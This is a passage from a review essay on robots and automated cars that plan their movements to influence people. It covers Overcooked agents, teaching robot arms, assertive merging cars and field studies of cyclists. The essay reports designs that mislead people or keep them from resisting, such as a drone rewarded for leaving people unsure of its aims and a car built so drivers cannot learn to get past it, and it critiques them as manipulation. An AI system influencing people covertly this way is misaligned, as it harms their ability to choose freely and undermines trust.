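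The benefit depends on the robot being right about which plan is better. If it is wrong, it misleads adaptable people but not stubborn ones. The method also gives people with their own preferences a reason to hold out, because in the example above a single refusal makes the robot give in. Bo and colleagues' handover robot, described earlier, used a related approach ten years later, but it made its suggestion visible and could ask the person to choose.

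### Learning influence from recorded play

Sadigh's car and the table-carrying robot both relied on a model of how people respond. In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) instead had a computer agent learn how to influence people from recordings of people playing with each other. They wanted to avoid training the agent by trial and error on people or building a simulated person for it to practise on.

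The experiment used a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two players share a kitchen, put three onions or tomatoes in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and deliver it. People tend to do whatever job comes next and rarely try to redirect a partner, so the recordings contained no examples of the influence the agent would need.

The agent could still work it out by combining pieces of different games. Reinforcement learning estimates how much each action is worth:

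value of an action = reward now + γ × value of the situation it leads to,

where γ is slightly below 1. Suppose that people who find a plate beside them pick it up half the time and go on to deliver a soup worth 20 points. Having a plate beside the partner is then worth about 10. In another game, a player picks up a plate by mistake and puts it down on a counter. The agent can infer that putting a plate down *beside the partner* is worth nearly 10, although nobody in the recordings did it for that purpose. The algorithm also marks down actions that are rare in the recordings, because its estimates for them are less reliable.

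In the first experiment, the researchers changed the rewards after recording the games. Soups counted double in one kitchen if the human delivered them, and in another if they contained only tomatoes. Ten people played with each agent. The new agent scored higher than one that imitated the recorded players, one that imitated only the best games, and one that trained in a simulator with copies of itself. In one game, the new agent left a plate near its partner and went to fetch ingredients. The partner then dropped an onion and plated the soup.

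Higher scores could simply mean the agent was a better cook. Hong and colleagues point out that pairs earned far more in the last 100 steps of a game than in the first 100, which suggests that coordination improved. But almost any pair would earn more later, because a game starts with no soup ready.

In the second experiment, tomato soups again counted double, and the agent estimated its human partner's current strategy from their recent moves. If the partner seemed to be heading for the onions, the agent stood in the way, and once they turned towards the tomatoes, it went back to its own work. It outscored several alternatives, including a version of LILI adapted to recorded data. This experiment also had a better control than the first. The researchers paired all the agents with a programmed partner that always took onions and couldn't be influenced. With that partner the agents did about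 equally well, so the successful agent's advantage with people seems to have come from changing what those people did.

The partner gained only in that the team scored more under the new rewards. The researchers designed the tasks for partners who pursue the ordinary reward, in which all soups are worth the same. It would be much simpler to tell such a partner that tomatoes are worth double than to block their way to the onions. Blocking makes more sense when the robot can't explain itself or the person won't listen. Hong and colleagues also warn that an agent with the wrong objective would lead people towards worse choices, and give recommender systems as an example.

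### Changing what a person learns

People gradually learn how an unfamiliar robot moves as they operate it, and the robot can affect what they learn. Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues studied people guiding a robot arm by pointing a finger in front of a webcam in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (2023). The arm drifted to one side, and people had to learn to correct for this while moving it to four points on a table.

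The researchers first recorded 12 people learning to do this without help and trained a neural network to predict how their beliefs about the arm changed. The network never saw those beliefs directly. It had to infer them from people's commands, on the assumption that each command was roughly the best one given what the person believed at the time. The robot then chose its own commands to maximise

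reward = −(error in the person's belief)² − (change to the person's command)²,

added up over time. The arm carried out the average of the person's command and the robot's. The first term gives the robot a reason to teach, and the second gives it a reason to stop once the person understands.

Ten other people used the arm with and without this teaching, for three runs of about a minute each. The teaching robot exaggerated the drift at first, much as the informed player in Li and colleagues' model exaggerates a movement to correct a partner's estimate faster. People's commands were significantly closer to the ideal with the teaching robot than without it.

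It is less certain that they *learned* faster. Faster learning should change the difference between the two conditions from the first half of the session to the second, but the evidence for this was only marginal (p = 0.098). The researchers also measured people's commands while the robot was still altering the arm's movement, and didn't test whether people could operate the arm better on their own after the teaching.

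Participants didn't rate their performance or their understanding of the arm any higher with the teaching robot. Tian and colleagues suggest that a minute was too short to feel the difference. They also model people as attributing everything the arm does to the arm itself and ignoring the robot's interference. The robot influenced people by making the drift look worse than it was, and this appears to have helped them without their being aware of it.

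The same method can change what a person wants. In a simulation, a person steered an object towards one of three trays without noticing that only one had room. A robot that expected the person to change their mind pushed hard towards the empty tray at first and needed to help less later. A robot that assumed the person's goal was fixed pushed too weakly to change it, and eventually stopped pushing and carried out the person's commands. Tian and colleagues built in the assumption that the robot knows best, so someone with a good reason to choose a different tray would have been better off with the robot that assumed a fixed goal.

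### Robots attached to the body

A robot strapped to a person's wrist affects them even if it isn't programmed to, because every push moves their hand. It can also measure a hundred times a second how hard they push back. This makes physical contact a good setting for testing game theory.

Li, Carboni and colleagues (2019) developed a robot controller that estimates how its user responds to errors and computes the robot's equilibrium strategy. According to Hafs, Farr and colleagues (2026), in *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance*, this controller outperformed one that ignored the user's strategy, but it assumed that people plan infinitely far ahead. It also had trouble when a task went well, because without observing errors it couldn't estimate how much the person cared about them.

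Hafs and colleagues' controller looks only 1.5 seconds ahead. Participants wore a motorised wrist support carrying a 1-kilogram load and moved a cursor up and down to follow a path on a screen. The robot knew the path too, so it didn't have to guess where the person was going. What it had to estimate was how much the person cared about accuracy compared with effort. Leaving out a small term for errors in speed, the two players' costs were

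person's cost = k × (error)² + (person's effort)²

robot's cost = 30 × (error)² + (1.5 − λ) × (robot's effort)² + (0.5 + λ) × (person's effort)².

The robot finds the value of k that best explains how the person pushed during the last quarter of a second. It then solves the game for the next 1.5 seconds, applies the first instant of its own equilibrium strategy and starts again. The researchers set λ between 0 and 1, and the robot does more of the work when λ is higher. (This λ is unrelated to the one that stood for inattention.)

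In the first experiment, ten people alternated between following the path and relaxing. The estimate of k rose over about 15 seconds when they followed the path and fell to almost zero when they relaxed, so it tracks whether someone is trying. In the second, 20 people worked with and without assistance, and the assistance reduced both their effort and their errors. About 74% of the variation in k was between people rather than within the same person, which supports estimating it for each user.

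These people clearly benefited, and they could feel the robot working. But the experiment compared the robot's help only with no assistance, so it doesn't show that game theory made the help more useful. A motor that just held up part of the load might also have reduced effort and errors.

The third experiment comes closest to testing whether people behave as the game predicts. The same 20 people worked with four values of λ in random order. As λ rose, they pushed less and the robot pushed more, but they followed the path almost as accurately as before. The two partners' forces rose and fell together most closely at the two middle settings. Hafs and colleagues call this compelling evidence that people control their movements in a game-like way.

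People did adjust to the robot, but the results fit the game less well than this suggests. In a simplified version of the game that covers a single moment, the person and robot should together supply 1 unit of torque, and any shortfall is the error. Both weight error at 3. The person weights their own effort at 1, and the robot weights its own at 1.5 − λ and gives the person's effort no weight. At equilibrium with λ = 0, the person supplies 0.5 and the robot 0.33. With λ = 1, the person supplies 0.3 and the robot 0.6, so the person does less even though they care just as much about accuracy.

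In the experiment, the estimate of k fell as λ rose. If people had fixed preferences and played the equilibrium, k should have stayed the same, since λ appears only in the robot's cost function. Either people cared less about accuracy when the robot did more, or the estimate reflected something the model leaves out. A person who relaxes whenever the load feels lighter would also push less as λ rises, without reasoning about the robot's strategy.

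The model's predictions of people's torque were also off by about 0.3 newton-metres on average, mostly because they were too low. This is a substantial error, since holding the robot and its load level takes about 1.06 newton-metres. Hafs and colleagues suspect that the model underestimates how much people correct for their own imprecise movements, and they accept that people may control their wrists quite differently from the algorithm.

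For a designer, the theory may matter less than the practical result that changing one number, λ, changed how much people contributed. A therapist could lower λ gradually as a patient recovers. At λ = 1, however, participants became more passive, and the consistent differences between them at lower settings disappeared. The study tested only healthy young adults moving one joint.

### When people cannot give the best response

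A planner that works out a person's best response usually assumes the person can carry it out. Edraki, Serré and colleagues (2026), in *Force-velocity coupling limits human adaptation in physical human–robot interaction*, show that this assumption can fail even when people are doing their best to cooperate. They asked 59 people to hold a robot's handle and follow it around an ellipse without pushing or dragging. The robot kept to its path whatever they did, so resisting gained them nothing.

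When people draw curves, they slow down at the bends in a regular way:

speed = K × (radius of curvature)^β,

where K sets the overall pace and β is about 1/3. The ellipse was 30 centimetres long and 10 wide, so the radius of curvature was 27 times as large on the flat sides as at the tips. A human-like robot with β = 1/3 therefore moved three times as fast along the sides as around the tips. A second version kept a constant speed (β = 0), and a third exaggerated the human pattern (β = 2/3) and moved nine times as fast along the sides.

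In the first experiment, 18 blindfolded people pushed against the robot in every condition. They pushed significantly harder when it moved at constant speed or exaggerated the human pattern. The direction of travel made little difference, which suggests that the problem has more to do with controlling the movement than with the mechanics of the arm. The forces were small, typically 1 to 2 newtons, though people can feel much smaller ones.

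The other 41 people practised one version each for about an hour a day over three days. Some of them could see a cursor that turned green when they pushed lightly and red when they pushed too hard. With the two unnatural movements, the unwanted forces fell only for these people. Those who relied on touch alone did not improve significantly, although they knew what the task was and had hundreds of attempts. With the human-like movement, practice made no significant difference.

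These robots weren't programmed to influence anyone, but the result limits how well a robot can steer people. A robot may interpret a person's resistance as stubbornness or a different goal when the person is trying to follow and can't. A robot that estimates adaptability from resistance would then give way for the wrong reason, and one that pushed harder would make the movement even more difficult to follow. Edraki and colleagues recommend that robots move in the human pattern where the job allows it. Where it doesn't, as in sanding or painting, they recommend showing people the forces they are applying, at least while they are learning.

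## How people adapt to an influential robot over repeated meetings

Someone who meets the same delivery robot at the bollards every morning will learn its habits. If the robot always nudges forward but then stops short, the person will eventually keep walking. With the figures used earlier, the robot loses 1.2 on average by nudging when 80% of people yield to it. If only 50% still yield after some experience, the average loss rises to 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.25, which is more than the 2 it would lose by waiting. A robot with a fixed partner model will still calculate a loss of 1.2 and keep nudging.

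### Drivers who learned to pass

Sagheb and colleagues tested how people adapt to an influential robot over repeated meetings, using a simulated car that treated each encounter as a new leader-follower game. The car scored more points the slower the human driver went, and lost 10 points for a collision. The driver scored more for going faster and lost 100 points for a collision. Each participant had 36 encounters with the car, 12 each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout.

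Forty-five people watched the start of each encounter online and chose whether to yield or pass. On the highway and at the intersection, they passed significantly more often in the last encounter than in the first. At the roundabout they rarely yielded, perhaps because they thought they had right of way, and how often they yielded didn't change significantly. Another ten people drove with a steering wheel and pedals. They got significantly further along the road in their last encounter than in their first, including at the roundabout.

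These ten drivers had practised on empty roads until they reached expert scores, so they probably didn't just get better at steering. They may have got better at driving around another car, whatever it did, and the experiment couldn't rule this out because it had no uninfluential car for comparison. But the simplest explanation is that the car was making them lose points and they worked out how to avoid it.

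### A partner model with two speeds

Sagheb and colleagues' remedy is a partner model in which people change in two ways. A driver's current strategy, such as driving defensively, can change from one moment or encounter to the next. The rule by which the driver picks a strategy changes more slowly:

action = function of (situation, strategy)

next strategy = function of (situation, both sides' actions, strategy, response rule)

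next response rule = function of (situation, both sides' actions, response rule).

A driver might begin with the rule "slow down if the car merges" and, after enough merges, adopt the rule "speed up before it can merge". The robot can see where everyone is but not the strategy or the rule, so it assigns probabilities to the possible strategies and rules and revises them as it watches the driver. It then picks actions for their effect on later encounters as well as the present one. LILI, described earlier, is a special case in which the response rule never changes. The ordinary leader-follower planner leaves the rule out.

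One of the simulations shows what a robot can gain from this. The simulated driver at first reacts to the car, but takes the initiative if the car has merged in front in more than three of the last six encounters. A car that merges every time therefore triggers the change after four encounters. A crash makes the driver cautious again. Over 100 encounters, the car with the two-speed model slowed the driver more than the car with the fixed model, and had fewer collisions. However, its model already included the two roles that the driver could switch between, and a real driver may follow a rule that the model doesn't include.

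The method also takes a lot of computation, and each additional person adds another strategy and another rule to track. Sagheb and colleagues tested it with only one person at a time.

### Tests with a drone and a car

For a study with a flying drone, the researchers replaced the full calculation with a simpler reward:

drone's reward = forward speed − 10 × collisions + weight × person's uncertainty about the drone's aims.

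The person's uncertainty, measured in bits, is greatest when they think the drone is equally likely to be trying to avoid collisions or not. In practice, the drone switched at random between crossing assertively, giving way only to people who came very close, and crossing defensively, giving way to people further away.

Eleven people carried blocks across a room to build a tower while the unpredictable drone repeatedly crossed their path. Each person had 25 encounters with this drone and 25 with one that used a fixed partner model and always gave way at the same distance. The unpredictable drone spent significantly less time backing up, which the researchers interpreted as people yielding to it. This measure is ambiguous because the drone itself decides when to back up. A drone that sometimes lets people come closer before it gives way could back up less even if they walk exactly as before.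 People seemed to insist on going first more often as they got used to the fixed-model drone, but the increase in its backing-up time was not statistically significant.

The driving study measured people's behaviour more directly. Twenty people drove a simulated car through 60 encounters with each of three autonomous cars, half on a highway and half at an intersection. One car used the fixed model, another used the same model with random noise added to its movements, and the third used the two-speed model. All three influenced people at the start. By the end, drivers had learned to counter the first two, and only the third could still slow them down or cross ahead of them. On average, people made significantly less progress with the two-speed car in both settings. At the intersection, it also had fewer collisions than the other two, but on the highway it had about as many as the noisy car.

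Participants rated the two-speed car the hardest to predict. They also felt they had to change their driving more for it than for either of the other cars.

### Trading influence against trust

People may not want to share a road with a car they can't predict. In *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026) designed a controller for a car that repeatedly merges in front of the same driver and has to balance its influence over the driver against the driver's trust.

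The BAIT controller estimates how the driver currently weighs progress against safety, and how likely the driver thinks it is that the car will give way. It considers 100 possible sequences of movements and effectively discards any with too high a risk of a collision or a failed merge. It scores the rest by

cost = β × influence cost + (1 − β) × trust cost

influence cost = 0.8 × (1 − U)² + 0.2 × b²

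trust cost = 0.9 × U² + 0.1 × (1 − b)²,

where b is the driver's belief that the car will give way, U is the uncertainty of that belief in bits, and β (beta) sets the balance. For three different beliefs, the costs are:

| Driver's belief that the car will give way | Influence cost | Trust cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| 50% | 0.05 | 0.93 |
| 90% | 0.39 | 0.20 |

With β = 1, the car optimizes only for influence, and it does much better by leaving the driver unsure whether it will give way than by convincing them that it won't. With β = 0, it optimizes only for trust and does best when the driver is sure of what it will do. So "trust" in this formula means predictability, and the controller doesn't estimate whether the driver actually trusts it.

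Mun and colleagues recommend the version that switches between the two settings. It aims for influence if fewer than 60% of its last five merges succeeded, or if the driver seems more than 70% sure that it will give way. Otherwise it aims for trust.

Thirty people drove through 20 merges with each of three versions. They made the most lane progress with the trust-only car, and more as the merges went on, because they learned that it would let them through. They made significantly less progress with the switching car, and the difference between that car and the influence-only one was not significant. People then rated each car on seven-point scales, with these medians:

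| Version | Trusted it to behave safely | Felt comfortable | Felt tense or uneasy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust only | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Switching | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Influence only | 2 | 2 | 5 |

For being able to anticipate the car, the median was 6 with the trust-only version and 4 with the switching one.

Mun and colleagues emphasise that people trusted the switching car significantly more than the influence-only car, while yielding to it about as much. Its median trust rating of 3 was still below the midpoint of the scale, however, so the typical driver did not trust it to behave safely. A manufacturer would have to decide whether a better merging record justifies this low trust, and the drivers the car merges in front of might disagree.

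The researchers also ran the switching version on a small electric vehicle, which merged ahead of a human-driven one over ten encounters. The test shows that the controller is fast enough for a real car, but it included no other controller for comparison.

### Is it unpredictability that works?

*Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Mun and colleagues, 2022), an earlier report of the drone study, argues that robots maintain influence by making their behaviour less predictable. The payoff table for the bollards suggests a different explanation, because it implies that a pedestrian should yield to any robot that goes with a probability above 1/7. A robot that leaves the pedestrian completely unsure is well above that threshold, but so is one that is certain to go. Unpredictability therefore helps a robot that people would otherwise expect to give way, but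 a robot known to be assertive shouldn't need it.

The studies with people can't distinguish between these explanations. The drone was unpredictable, but some of the time it was also more assertive. The two-speed car was hard to predict, but perhaps only because it kept adjusting to the driver. The noisy car's loss of influence doesn't clearly count against unpredictability as an explanation, because the noise only added random variation to the same plan, and people found that car easier to predict than the two-speed one.

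Sagheb, Mun and colleagues paired their unpredictable car with five kinds of simulated driver. It slowed all five more than the fixed-model car did. One kind formed no beliefs about the car from past encounters, so doubt that builds up over repeated meetings can't fully explain the slowing.

To settle the matter, Mun and colleagues tested a car that was assertive but predictable. Simulated drivers' total lane progress was 1,963 with this car, compared with 1,958 with the trust-only car and 1,534 with the influence-only car. The researchers concluded that predictability determines influence, and that it matters little whether the driver expects the car to yield or to push in.

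But Mun and colleagues had programmed the simulated driver to behave this way, based on the earlier findings of Sagheb's group, so the simulation can't independently support those findings. The driver became cautious when its uncertainty rose above 0.75 bits, and aggressive when its uncertainty stayed below 0.70 bits for six time steps. It would therefore turn aggressive if it stayed more than about 81% sure that the car would give way, or equally sure that it wouldn't. A person who drove like this would speed up towards a car because they were confident it wouldn't move. The 30 real drivers never met the assertive, predictable car, though that would be the most useful comparison to see.

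### A robot that announced its strategy

In other situations, a robot does better by telling people what it will do. Whiting, Gautam and colleagues (2020), in *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation*, studied a game called the Block Dilemma. Two players take turns picking from nine blocks until each has three. If a player's blocks all share a colour or a shape, or have nothing in common, the player earns their value in cents. Any other combination loses a quarter of its value.

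The squares are the best set, so a player who gets them every round does very well but leaves the other worse off. Two players can also take turns, with one getting the squares and the other the triangles. On average, both do better this way than by settling for safe, middling sets in every round. But whoever gives up the squares first has to trust that they will get them later.

People find it hard to arrange turn-taking without communicating. Among ten pairs who couldn't communicate, none took turns with the squares, and players earned an average of 67 cents a round, compared with $1.08 in ten pairs who could talk.

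The researchers then had 45 people play 15 rounds each against a robot arm. The arm used an algorithm, introduced in *Cooperating with machines*, that combines learning with signals to the partner. The algorithm starts with a high target for its earnings and lowers it only if its earnings fall short. So in early rounds it mostly tries either to take turns or to get the squares every time, rather than choosing the safe option that silent human pairs prefer.

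When the robot gave no signals, players cooperated in only about 25% of rounds, and they and the robot often fought over blocks until both lost money. Cooperation more than doubled when the robot announced its strategy. With announcements, people earned an average of 76 cents a round instead of 46 cents, and the robot earned $1.04 instead of 76 cents. Cooperation also more than doubled when the robot only showed facial expressions and talked about its feelings, without announcing its strategy.

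In another experiment, ten people played in silence against a person who was secretly following the algorithm's choices. The results were similar to those with the silent robot, and these pairs fought significantly more than ordinary human pairs. The extra fighting seems to have come mainly from the algorithm's strategy rather than from people's attitudes to robots.

The payoffs explain much of the contrast with the highway. In Sagheb and colleagues' driving game, each unit of speed added a point to the driver's score and took one from the car's. Apart from avoiding a crash, the two had no reason to cooperate, and a car that announced its next move would only have helped the driver get past. In the Block Dilemma, the pair together earned $1.80 a round with announcements and $1.22 without, so both could gain by reaching an understanding.

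The bollards case falls between the two. Only one party can go first, but if they take turns, each loses 1 point on average instead of 2.86 in the mixed equilibrium. A robot that announced "you first today, me tomorrow" could make both better off. But a pedestrian who has learned that the robot always gives way loses nothing now, so accepting the offer would leave them worse off. Taking turns also requires meeting again. The players in the Block Dilemma had 15 rounds to return a favour or punish a broken promise, while many pedestrians will meet a given robot only once.

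A robot can be open about its intent and still be unfair. In 12 of the 22 sessions with announcements, the robot proposed that it should always have the squares, while people proposed this for themselves in four. Across all conditions, the robot earned 90 cents a round and its partners earned 61.

### The charge of manipulation

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) identify four elements in published accounts of manipulation: an incentive to change people, intent to do so, covertness and harm. They use "intent" to mean only that the system can be understood as planning for the effect. The robots in these studies are designed to plan their movements to change what people do, so they have both the incentive and the intent. Whether they manipulate people therefore depends on covertness and harm.

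Carroll and colleagues reject the view that all intentional influence is manipulation, because it would condemn software that orders maths exercises to help students learn more. They suggest that when people are aware of influence, it is persuasion if they accept it and coercion if they don't. Manipulation probably requires some covertness. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) agrees that covertness is a useful sign of manipulation but argues that it can't be the whole definition, because emotional pressure, such as a guilt trip, can be manipulative even when it is in plain sight.

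An obvious test of a robot's influence is whether its signal is true. A robot arm that bends its path away from the wrong cup gives the onlooker true information. The drone did nearly the opposite, since its reward penalised collisions but its movements were meant to make people doubt that it cared about avoiding them. Sagheb, Mun and colleagues acknowledge that robots may mislead people to maintain influence. But truth isn't a complete defence. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who deliberately keeps a traveller off a plane by talking about real plane crashes.

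In *Trust-Aware Embodied Bayesian Persuasion for Mixed-Autonomy*, Peng, Driggs-Campbell and Dong (2025) write that deliberate unpredictability can be criticised as "strategic dishonesty". They instead propose Bayesian persuasion, a theory from economics in which the sender publicly commits to a rule for sending signals before knowing the facts.

The standard example is a prosecutor who chooses how to investigate and must report the result honestly. Thirty per cent of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts anyone who is at least 50% likely to be. A perfect investigation would lead the judge to convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor instead chooses one that flags every guilty defendant and three sevenths of the innocent ones. Half of those flagged are guilty, so the judge convicts them all, or 60% of defendants. The judge knows exactly how the investigation works but gains nothing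 from it, because 70% of the verdicts are correct, the same as if the judge had acquitted everyone.

Peng and colleagues apply this to a car at an intersection that means to go in 20% of encounters and to stop in the rest. A human driver either drives on regardless or waits to see if the way is clear. The car always nudges forward if it means to go, and its announced rule lets it sometimes nudge when it means to stop. Drivers don't fully trust the signal, so their new belief is a weighted average:

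belief after the nudge = (1 − trust) × belief before + trust × belief from Bayes' rule.

In the simulated case, trust is 0.6 and drivers become careful when they think the car is at least 40% likely to go. The car can then nudge in 22% of the encounters where it means to stop. This makes drivers careful in about 38% of all encounters, compared with 20% under a fully honest signal. Nudging cannot make a driver careful if their trust is below 0.25.

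This is more open than the drone's method, but nearly half of the nudges (47%) come from a car that is about to stop. Under Peng and colleagues' payoffs, a driver gains 1 point by driving on when the car stops, loses 3 by driving on when it goes, and loses 1 by holding back needlessly. Drivers average 0.2 points with no signal, 0.45 with the persuasive signal and 0.8 with an honest one. The persuasive signal therefore helps drivers, but they give up 0.35 points compared with an honest signal so that they will drive more carefully.

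The defence also assumes that drivers know the rule. Few people will read a car's signalling policy, so Peng and colleagues choose the size of the nudge to make a driver's intuitive reading agree with the announced odds. This works only if the car predicts the driver's intuitions correctly. In their simulation, a car that overestimated trust nudged too little to persuade anyone, then went ahead as if it had succeeded, and crashed in about 20% of encounters. They have not yet tested the method with people.

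Whether a person can refuse matters as much as whether the signal is true. Carroll and colleagues cite a definition of coercion as leaving someone only one acceptable choice. A car that has already merged fits this definition quite well, because the driver behind it can think clearly and still has to brake. A robot that nudges towards the bollards but can still stop leaves the pedestrian a real choice. People can also refuse by learning, over repeated meetings, to get past an influential car, and the two-speed model is designed to keep this refusal from working. That is defensible if the driver is speeding, but harder to defend if it only saves the robot a few seconds.

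One way to judge whose goals the influence serves is to ask whether the person would have been better off without the robot's action, a test that Carroll and colleagues discuss. The answer depends on what the robot would have done instead. At the bollards, a pedestrian who gives way to an assertive robot does worse than with one that always gives way, but better on average than with an undecided one. The answer is clearer in the highway experiment, because the car's only purpose was to slow the driver, and the driver's score was lower as a result. The drone's reward didn't include the person's progress.

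### Robots that never influence anyone

Defenders of influence can reply that not influencing people is worse. In the best example from these studies, real drivers learned to exploit the trust-only BAIT car's willingness to give way. *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports an online experiment in which people bullied a self-driving car out of its right of way in a simplified driving scenario. They did it again significantly less often when the car adapted its driving to punish them. In Peng and colleagues' simulation, cars that never signalled had no collisions but yielded to every human driver they met, which sometimes caused severe congestion.

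*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* reports that people tend to cooperate less with artificial agents than with other people when they know which they are dealing with, but not in every culture. A robot that is firm enough to avoid being exploited in one place may therefore be needlessly rude in another.

I think the reply succeeds against the idea that robots should always give way. It doesn't justify misleading people.

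Drivers need to understand why a car is punishing bullying, and people taking turns with a robot need to know whose turn it is. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* describes an experiment in which people exchanged messages with a partner before deciding whether to cooperate. They knew when the partner was a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. They cooperated about as much with fair programs as with other people, but less with programs that were selfish or always cooperated.

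Participants met a new partner in every round, so the fair programs didn't rely on punishing anyone later. However, the programs could use two rounds of messages to come across as fair. A robot approaching the bollards has only a few seconds and must still brake for anyone who steps out, so its movements would have to show both that it will take its turn and that it will let others take theirs.

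## Observations on shared paths and public roads

In simulators, people who repeatedly met a car that always gave way learned to get past it. On real paths and roads, encounters aren't scored, so researchers record where people walk, ride and drive, and infer who gave way to whom.

Many of these studies measure how narrowly two people missed each other. A common measure is post-encroachment time, or PET:

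PET = time when the second person reaches the shared spot − time when the first person leaves it.

If the cyclist clears the gap between the bollards when the pedestrian is still 2.8 metres away, a pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second gets there 2 seconds later, so the post-encroachment time (PET) is 2 seconds. A PET of zero means a crash. *Interacting with a virtual cyclist in Mixed reality affects pedestrian walking* (Kamalasanan, Krüger and Sester, 2024) contrasts PET with time to collision, which predicts when two people would collide if both kept their speed and direction. PET needs no such assumption because it describes what happened, but it doesn't show who adapted. The pedestrian in the example may have walked steadily all the way, or stopped and started again.

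### Pedestrians crossing a cyclist's path

The largest set of observations comes from Vincken (2025), in *Pedestrian-Cyclist Interactions*. Sensors at two intersections on a Dutch university campus recorded more than 289,000 trajectories in a month. Vincken found 7,310 interactions between pedestrians and cyclists, of which 4,780 were crossings involving one pedestrian and one cyclist.

Pedestrians were more likely to stop when the post-encroachment time (the gap between one person leaving the crossing point and the other reaching it) was under 3 seconds, especially if they crossed after the cyclist. About 35% of that group stopped. The average stopping distance was just over 3 metres, or about two seconds' walk, but 2.5 metres for people who had been walking alongside the bike path before crossing. About 20% of those who crossed behind a cyclist veered from a straight line, often slightly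 towards the cyclist to get across sooner. A delivery robot in the cyclist's place could easily mistake this for a refusal to yield.

Stopping changes the PET, so the link between the two must be interpreted carefully. A pedestrian who would have arrived half a second after the cyclist, but stops for two seconds, appears in the data with a PET of 2.5 seconds. Vincken's method of predicting the PET while the two are still approaching is more informative. When the predicted PET fell below 1 second, pedestrians were more likely to stop or slow down, so they seem to respond to the risk of a collision. However, Vincken analysed only the pedestrians, and the cyclists may have been adapting too.

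Kamalasanan and colleagues removed that uncertainty with a virtual cyclist who never adapted. Five people wore headsets that showed the cyclist riding across a real room, and they walked across its path at a slow, normal or fast pace. The researchers told them that the cyclist wouldn't react to them. In 33 of 44 trials, they let it go first:

| | Cyclist first | Pedestrian first |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 33 | 11 |
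| Average PET | 2.23 s | 1.68 s |
| Average distance apart at that moment | 2.11 m | 1.37 m |
| Average closest distance | 1.00 m | 0.81 m |

The pedestrian went first in 11 trials. Seven of these were at the fast pace, and two people accounted for ten of the 11. One of those two tended to walk more slowly than the other three participants, so speed alone doesn't explain the choice to go first.

According to the payoff table, a pedestrian should always yield to a cyclist who is certain to go. The people who went first had 1.68 seconds to spare on average, so their choice doesn't really contradict the table, which leaves out the possibility of arriving early enough to avoid a conflict. The pilot had five participants and no statistical tests, so it mainly shows that the method is workable.

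### Cyclists negotiating with cyclists and drivers

In *Cyclist conflict behavior in shared spaces*, Marbus (2025) had pairs of cyclists meet at four angles in an open area without traffic rules. The cyclists avoided each other mainly by steering, not by changing speed. Marbus built a statistical model to predict which rider would yield, using factors such as the difference in their arrival times, their initial speeds, their gender and whether they stopped pedalling. The model was correct 80% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss if one rider in each pair always yields.

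Riders who approached from the left were more likely to yield. This matches the Dutch rule that traffic from the right has priority, so riders may have applied it here. Riders were also more likely to yield if they were faster and reached the interaction area first, which is the reverse of a leader-follower game, where the leader has the advantage. Perhaps cyclists can steer behind someone so easily that going first isn't worth contesting. The dataset was small, though, and Marbus recommends collecting more observations from real traffic.

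Cyclists risk more in conflicts with cars. In Sweden, they usually have priority at intersections without signals, but *Computational models for safe interactions between automated vehicles and cyclists* (Mohammadi, 2025) cites a finding that drivers fail to yield to them in 42% of cases. Mohammadi combined recordings of real traffic with simulator studies. Who yielded depended on the difference in arrival times and on how well the cyclist and driver could see each other. Cyclists' head movements and pedalling also helped predict the outcome. A bicycle keeps rolling for a while after its rider stops pedalling, so pedalling may reveal an intention to yield before speed does.

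Professional drivers were less likely than other drivers to yield to cyclists. They may value their time more, or they may have learned that cyclists usually stop. A recording of their movements can't show which reason applies.

Gestures matter most where no rule or signal determines who goes first. Al-Taie, Abdrabou and colleagues (2023), in *Keep it Real*, observed 414 encounters between drivers and cyclists at five sites in Glasgow. Drivers and cyclists rarely interacted at intersections with traffic control, but they negotiated elsewhere. Cyclists changing lanes used arm gestures and looked over their shoulders, while drivers at roundabouts used their indicators and head movements. In a second study, 12 cyclists wore eye-tracking glasses while riding. They looked at road markings and signs where these controlled the traffic, and at the sides and windows of vehicles where there was no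 traffic control.

This supports the idea that people look for something to break the tie between two equilibria, and negotiate only when the road doesn't provide it. But a single observer made all the notes during rush hour and couldn't see eye contact from the roadside.

Automated vehicles may not give people the cues they look for. Al-Taie and colleagues describe earlier observations of very cautious automated shuttles whose intentions were unclear to cyclists. Shuttles and cyclists sometimes braked hard, and some cyclists steered away from the shuttle, exposing themselves to oncoming traffic. *Consensus-Aware AV Behavior* (2025) reports that pedestrians slowed down near automated vehicles even when the vehicles moved smoothly. Human drivers braked more noticeably at key moments, which may have reassured pedestrians that the drivers were yielding. If so, a gentle stop that is comfortable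 for passengers may be hard for pedestrians to recognise. Pedestrians might also have slowed down simply because they weren't used to the vehicles.

### Robotaxis that drive more assertively

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has confirmed that it made its cars less deferential. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, said the company had been trying to make them "confidently assertive" (Bindley, 2025, *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*). He said that passive cars become disruptive and that Waymo needed the change to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco.

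Waymo's cars had been known for letting others go first at stop signs. Bindley describes one that set off alongside a neighbouring car at a four-way stop instead of waiting its turn, and another that accelerated as soon as a pedestrian had passed in front of it. Waymos will now also cross a double yellow line to get around a stopped delivery truck. Six months earlier, SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025) had described a newspaper's ride-along with the engineering professor William Riggs. Among the new behaviours, the cars would start to roll at a crosswalk when a pedestrian had nearly finished crossing. According to WDEF's *Driverless Taxis Display Human-Like Behaviors on San Francisco Streets*, Waymo says it wants its cars to blend in and be more predictable.

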